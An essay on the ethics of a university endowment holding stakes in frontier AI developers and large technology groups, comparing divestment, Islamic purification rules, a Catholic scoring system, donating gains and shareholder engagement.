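Suppose a university has a $10 billion endowment. It owns a $50 million stake in a private company that builds frontier AI, and it bought that stake from the company in a funding round. The other $9.95 billion is in a fund that tracks the MSCI World index of large and medium-sized companies in developed countries.

Microsoft made up 4.11 per cent of this index at the end of October, Alphabet 3.28 per cent, Amazon 2.60 per cent and Meta 1.51 per cent (MSCI, 2026). The endowment therefore has about $1.14 billion in these four companies. It has another $520 million in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use and accounts for 5.25 per cent of the index. Anthropic was not yet in the index, but the shares it sold were worth about $90 billion at the end of November, or 0.1 per cent of the index's total value, which adds $10 million.

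So the endowment has 23 times as much money in the four technology groups as in the developer its trustees chose. Most of these groups' business is unrelated to frontier AI. But even if only a fifth of their value depends on it, the endowment has more than four times as much money in frontier AI through them as through its direct stake.

Suppose the trustees have concluded that companies racing to build frontier AI are wronging the people they endanger, and that the endowment's shareholder votes won't change this. The university has never taken a position on AI.

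| Holding | Taint | Clean hands | Integrity | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stake, $50 million | Sell when this is cheap | Put in no more money; sell now if owners are complicit | No reason to sell | Explain the stake; refuse the next round publicly |
| Anthropic, $10 million through the fund | Avoid if nearly free | Avoid if owners are complicit | No reason to sell | No need to sell |
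| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, $1.14 billion through the fund | Keep, because selling could cost too much | Sell if owners are complicit; otherwise keep | No reason to sell | Criticise their AI work; no need to sell |
| Nvidia, $520 million through the fund | Keep, for the same reason | Weaker case for selling, since it supplies the racers | No reason to sell | No need to sell |

The direct stake is the worst of these holdings on almost any view. The trustees chose it, and the company received their money. Selling the stake will not get that money back from the company, so clean hands most clearly requires them not to invest in the next round.

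Selling the stake may be expensive, because few people buy shares in private companies and buyers often want a discount. A 10 per cent discount would cost the endowment $5 million, enough for 100 scholarships of $50,000. This seems too much to pay to avoid taint, especially if the company will list in a year or two and the trustees can then sell at the market price. But if owning the stake makes the university complicit, waiting for a better price is a poor excuse. Langtry exempts people who would face a very great burden, but $5 million is only 0.05 per cent of this endowment.

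Nobody at the university chose to own shares in Anthropic, and the holding is one-thousandth of the fund. Suppose a version of the fund without it costs an extra 0.02 per cent a year. The university would pay $2 million a year to avoid owning $10 million of shares, which would be absurd if taint were the only reason. If the fee also covered removing every other company the trustees objected to, or if the manager charged nothing extra, the trustees would have a better case for switching.

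Taint isn't a strong enough reason to take the risk of excluding the four technology groups, which make up 11.5 per cent of the fund. If they did 10 percentage points better than the rest of the market in a year, a fund without them would fall behind by about 1.15 points, or $114 million, which is more than a quarter of the endowment's annual spending if it spends 4 per cent of its value. If they did 10 points worse, the university would gain about as much, but trustees who have promised scholarships have reason to worry more about the loss.

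Complicity might be a strong enough reason to sell. If the four groups returned only half a percentage point a year more than their replacements, leaving them out would cost about $5.7 million a year, which a university with $10 billion can't easily call a very great burden. The trustees' decision about more than a billion dollars therefore depends largely on whether they accept Langtry's argument that a board acts on behalf of every shareholder. If they are unsure, as they probably should be, their doubt counts more against an expensive sale than a cheap one.

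Nvidia mostly sells to the companies in the AI race instead of competing with them, which makes its shareholders less complicit. But its profits may depend on the race more than Alphabet's do, since Alphabet would still sell advertisements if everyone stopped training larger models. An investor who wants no stake in the race's success should probably worry more about Nvidia than about Alphabet.

Integrity counts for little in the table because the university has made no commitment that holding the shares would break. But a foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes would contradict its purpose by owning a stake in an AI developer, much as a cancer charity would by owning tobacco shares. Its trustees could use Tallinn's defence, that the shares will be worth most when the foundation most needs money, but they would have to explain this to donors who thought they were paying to slow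 the race.

Expressive reasons rarely require the university to sell its shares in AI companies, since a public letter about Alphabet's AI work, for example, would be clearer and cheaper than selling Alphabet shares. A private AI company's next funding round is a better occasion for a refusal, because the company will have asked the university for money and the trustees can explain why they declined.

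### If almost nothing is clean

The table covers seven companies, but the same objections could apply to many more. Electricity companies power the data centres, banks lend to the builders, and supermarkets pay to use the models. If the trustees sold all their shares and bought government bonds, they would be lending to governments that use AI and want more of it. If they kept the money in a bank account, the bank would lend it out.

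The philosopher Avery Kolers drew attention to the "pervasiveness of investment" and to what he called the Austere Conclusion, that an investor who followed such objections consistently would have almost nothing left to own. Someone who needs little income might accept this conclusion, but a university that has to pay salaries can't, so it looks like a reason to doubt the objections that lead to it.

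Dietsch's proposal for pension funds suggests two ways to limit which companies a fund excludes. One is to rank companies and exclude only the worst, as one portfolio on Dietsch's menu does with polluters. The other is to start from members' actual convictions. A member who can't bear to own an arms company may not object to owning a supermarket where its workers buy lunch, and a fund can respect her conviction without excluding every company to which it could logically extend.

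Ranking companies works well for taint if taint is a weak reason that comes in degrees, because avoiding the ten worst companies then removes much of it at little cost. But ranking works badly for complicity, because someone who must not take part in robberies isn't excused by avoiding the ten most violent gangs.

Basing a fund's exclusion list on its members' convictions keeps the list short, but doesn't show that it names the right companies. Members may overlook a company because it is familiar or because they like its products. For example, a member may object to Anthropic but not to Microsoft only because Microsoft also makes spreadsheet software.

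A better way to stop the taint spreading is to ask what each investor has a stake in. Shareholders in an AI developer gain if it keeps taking risks and nobody stops it, and so do Nvidia's. A supermarket's shareholders hardly gain, because if the government banned the most dangerous models, the supermarket would use a safer one and sell as much as before. The taint therefore fades within a few steps of the developer and, where AI is concerned, most of the 1,248 companies in the index are nearly free of it.

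This answer is less help to someone who worries about every kind of wrong at once. Other companies in the index pollute rivers, cheat customers or mistreat workers, and together they could make up a large part of it. Many of these companies do the wrong themselves, so she can't avoid the Austere Conclusion by tracing connections and needs some rule about how much wrong is too much.

### Income limits and purified dividends

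Islamic finance has such a rule. Islamic law forbids Muslims to profit from alcohol, gambling, pork or interest, but most large companies earn some interest on their cash, so a ban on every company with any forbidden income would rule out most of the stock market. Many Islamic scholars and index providers therefore allow a company whose main business is permissible if no more than 5 per cent of its income comes from forbidden sources. They usually also limit its debts, often to about a third of its value.

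The investor must then purify what she receives by giving the forbidden part to charity. Suppose she owns $200,000 of shares in an airline that gets 3 per cent of its income from selling alcohol. The airline passes the 5 per cent test. If it pays her $4,000 in dividends, she gives away

$$4{,}000 \times 0.03 = 120$$

dollars and keeps the remaining $3,880. She is returning something that was never properly hers, so she may not count the $120 towards the charity she already owes. If the shares also rise by $20,000, some scholars would have her give away 3 per cent of that gain too, which is another $600, while others require her to purify only the dividends.

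Combining a limit with purification is more attractive than using a limit alone. A limit implies that an airline with 4.9 per cent of its income from alcohol is clean and one with 5.1 per cent is not. Purification softens this, because the owner of the permitted airline still has to admit that something is wrong with part of her income and do something about it. This is a small version of what Walzer wanted from politicians, who may do what they have to but shouldn't pretend they did nothing wrong.

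Applied to AI, a 5 per cent limit would exclude the endowment's private developer and Anthropic, since nearly all their income comes from AI. It might admit a technology group that sells mostly advertisements or groceries. Many people would want roughly this result, but income is a poor measure of the risk from AI. The harm from alcohol rises roughly in line with sales, so income is a reasonable guide to it, but an AI company might earn nothing from its most dangerous model because it is still training it. A group that gets 2 per cent of its income from AI could also pose a greater risk than a small developer that gets all its income from AI.

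For a danger of this kind, a yes-or-no rule seems better. Norway's fund excludes companies for nuclear weapons work regardless of what share of their income comes from it. An endowment could likewise exclude any company that trains models above a certain level of capability without meeting a safety standard, whatever else the company sells. This rule would exclude the biggest companies in the index, which would bring back the cost that income limits avoid.

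Purification is even harder to apply. If the four technology groups paid dividends of 0.5 per cent and earned a fifth of their income from AI, the endowment would receive about $5.7 million a year from them and give away $1.1 million. But it would give away nothing for a loss-making developer that pays no dividend, even though AI is that developer's whole business. Investors in such companies hope to profit from a rising share price, so a purification rule for AI would have to cover capital gains.

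### A Catholic scoring system and a Muslim investor's test

Religious investors have long thought about these problems, but much of their advice concerns older industries. Two detailed examples, one Catholic and one Muslim, don't mention AI companies, though their principles apply to such companies.

*Morally Responsible Investing*, by Capizzi, Grabowski and colleagues at the Catholic University of America, starts from the traditional Catholic distinction between two ways of helping with a wrong. Someone who helps and shares the wrongdoer's bad intention cooperates formally and is guilty of the same wrong, while someone who helps without sharing it cooperates materially. Many theologians hold that material cooperation is wrong if the help is indispensable, but can otherwise be permissible for a good enough reason.

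This separates the endowment's holdings quite sharply. If the private developer couldn't have raised the money elsewhere, the trustees gave it indispensable help, and their good intentions are no defence. If other investors were ready to provide the money, the trustees need only a proportionate reason, as they do for the shares in the index fund. A steady return for scholarships might be proportionate to a tiny share in a modest wrong. It is less clear that such a return could be proportionate to a risk to everyone's life, even though the university's help is so slight.

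Capizzi and colleagues also propose scoring companies for wrongdoing. An investor gives a company up to 100 points each for its purpose, methods and culture, then adds the purpose score, two thirds of the methods score and one third of the culture score. In their example, a vaccine company gets 0 for its purpose, which is good, 75 for its methods because it uses embryonic stem cells, and 10 for its culture, for a total of about 54. They think no investment is justified in a company that scores 75 or more. Between 50 and 75, large investors should press for urgent change and small ones should probably stay away.

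Someone who thinks an AI developer makes a useful product recklessly might give it 0 for purpose, 80 for methods and 10 for culture. The combined score is about 57, which means the developer has severe problems but isn't beyond hope. The system is flawed because a company with a harmless purpose can never score more than 67 for its methods alone. It could risk everyone's life to make a good product and still not reach 75. Capizzi and colleagues say the numbers are only a rough guide, and an investor who noticed this flaw would be right to ignore the numbers. She might also decide that building something nobody can control is the company's purpose and not just its method.

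Capizzi and colleagues hold that responsibility grows with the size of a stake, and they treat anyone with more than 10,000 shares as a large owner, whatever the company's size. The endowment has roughly 109,000 Anthropic shares through its fund, which is less than one hundred-thousandth of the company. It would therefore count as a large owner despite having practically no influence. Capizzi and colleagues leave open how to treat index funds, but they insist that investors can't delegate their moral obligations to a manager. If that is true of a manager who picks shares, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be true of one who tracks an index.

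In *Does divesting shares for ethical or religious reasons produce real change?*, Amin (2020) describes a simpler test. He is a Muslim investor who has never bought shares in a brewery, and he asks why someone who would never want to own a whole brewery would buy a fraction of one. He thinks screening shares lets investors live by their beliefs, but reducing the harm from alcohol requires other policies.

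The brewery test is appealing because it ignores how small an investor's share is. It needs care with AI, since a person who fears the technology might want to own a whole AI company so that she could shut it down. She should instead ask whether she would be willing to own the whole company and run it exactly as its present managers do. Many people who own a small part of an AI company through a pension would probably say no.

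### What selling cleans

If the trustees sell the direct stake, they will no longer have an interest in the developer's success, and its board will no longer act for them, but the buyer takes on both. This is Cahn's puzzle again for people who think ownership itself is wrong. It is less of a problem for people who worry about taint, since taint gives each person a reason to look after her own standing, not to reduce the total amount of taint. A tenant who moves out of a gangster's building has not wronged the next tenant, at least if she hides nothing from him.

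Some companies buy back their own shares. If the trustees sold to one of them, no new owner would replace them, and the company would have less cash. But each remaining shareholder would own a slightly larger part of the same business, so the sale wouldn't reduce the total amount of ownership either.

The gain from selling is more troubling than who buys the stake. Faisal describes early investors in Anthropic whose stakes are worth roughly 15 times what they paid. If the endowment paid $10 million for its $50 million stake and the trustees sell, they keep a gain of $40 million. That gain exists because buyers expect the developer to earn a great deal in future, so the trustees would profit from the expected success of a business that they say ought not to succeed.

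The sale therefore ends the university's financial interest in what the developer does next, which matters most for taint. It also ends any complicity that comes from ownership, but not the university's responsibility for having funded the company. The university keeps its profit, which critics will mention first. They would more readily believe a university that sold at a loss, even though it would have behaved no better.

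Trustees have a good answer to the critic if they sold as soon as they concluded that the developer was wronging people, since they made most of the gain before they saw anything wrong. They can't give that answer if they reached that conclusion when the stake was worth $10 million and held it until it was worth $50 million.

### Giving the gains away

The obvious remedy is to give the $40 million away. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities are already preparing for large gifts from people Anthropic has made rich.

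Giving away the profits is a direct answer to the complaint about profiting, especially if the money goes to people the company has harmed. When the harm is a possible catastrophe, those people are hard to identify, because everyone is in danger and nobody has been hurt by it yet. The nearest equivalent to compensation is probably to spend the money on reducing the danger, although Wei Dai's doubts about finding projects that reliably do so are a reason for caution.

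An endowment can't easily clean a tainted gain by giving it to charity, because all its returns already go to charity. If spending the gain on scholarships were enough, no university could ever have a tainted investment. The Muslim investor can't use her $120 for something she owed anyway, and the same rule presumably applies to a university. It would have to give the money to somebody else, and the law may not let trustees do that unless the gift serves the university's purposes.

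Donations do nothing to clean an investor's hands. Capizzi and colleagues illustrate this with Al Capone, whose soup kitchens did not make up for his crimes. The comparison is harsh on small shareholders, who have committed no crime, but it is fair for an investor who plans to buy more shares in a company she condemns and offset the purchase with a donation.

A promise to donate shares can also give the charity a financial interest in the share price. Suppose a group that campaigns for AI regulation hires 30 people because a donor has promised it $20 million of shares in an AI developer. If the group won a strict new law that halved the value of those shares, it would lose $10 million. It could protect itself by asking the donor to sell the shares first and give cash. Any charity that works on AI has good reason to insist on this simple precaution.

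### Staying to engage

Engaging with a company doesn't always remove the need to sell or give. Capizzi and colleagues expect engagement even of investors whose holdings are permissible, and they don't think a perfunctory letter or an occasional resolution is enough. An investor whose best efforts are clearly failing should consider moving her money.

The endowment's influence depends on the developer's size. Its $50 million would be 1 per cent of a company worth $5 billion, and the founders might take a call from its trustees. The same stake would be 0.004 per cent of Anthropic, whose shares were worth about $1.27 trillion after the first day of trading. The university may have no votes on its index holdings, because the fund's manager usually casts them. A sovereign fund like GIC is much better placed to be heard, so it has less excuse for saying nothing.

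An investor can answer the clean-hands objection by engaging seriously with the company, if this has a real chance of making the company safer, as it does when she holds a decisive vote. Engagement doesn't remove taint, because she still gains from the business while she tries to change it, but taint is too weak a reason to give up such a chance. Integrity may require engagement from an institution that has committed itself to making AI safer. Engagement also has expressive value if the institution publishes what it asked for and how the company replied.

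Trustees can make engagement harder to use as an excuse by deciding in advance what would count as failure. They might ask the developer to let outside experts test its models before release, give it 18 months, and announce that they will sell if it refuses. They should also decide beforehand what they will do if the shares double in the meantime, because that is when they will be most tempted to extend the deadline.
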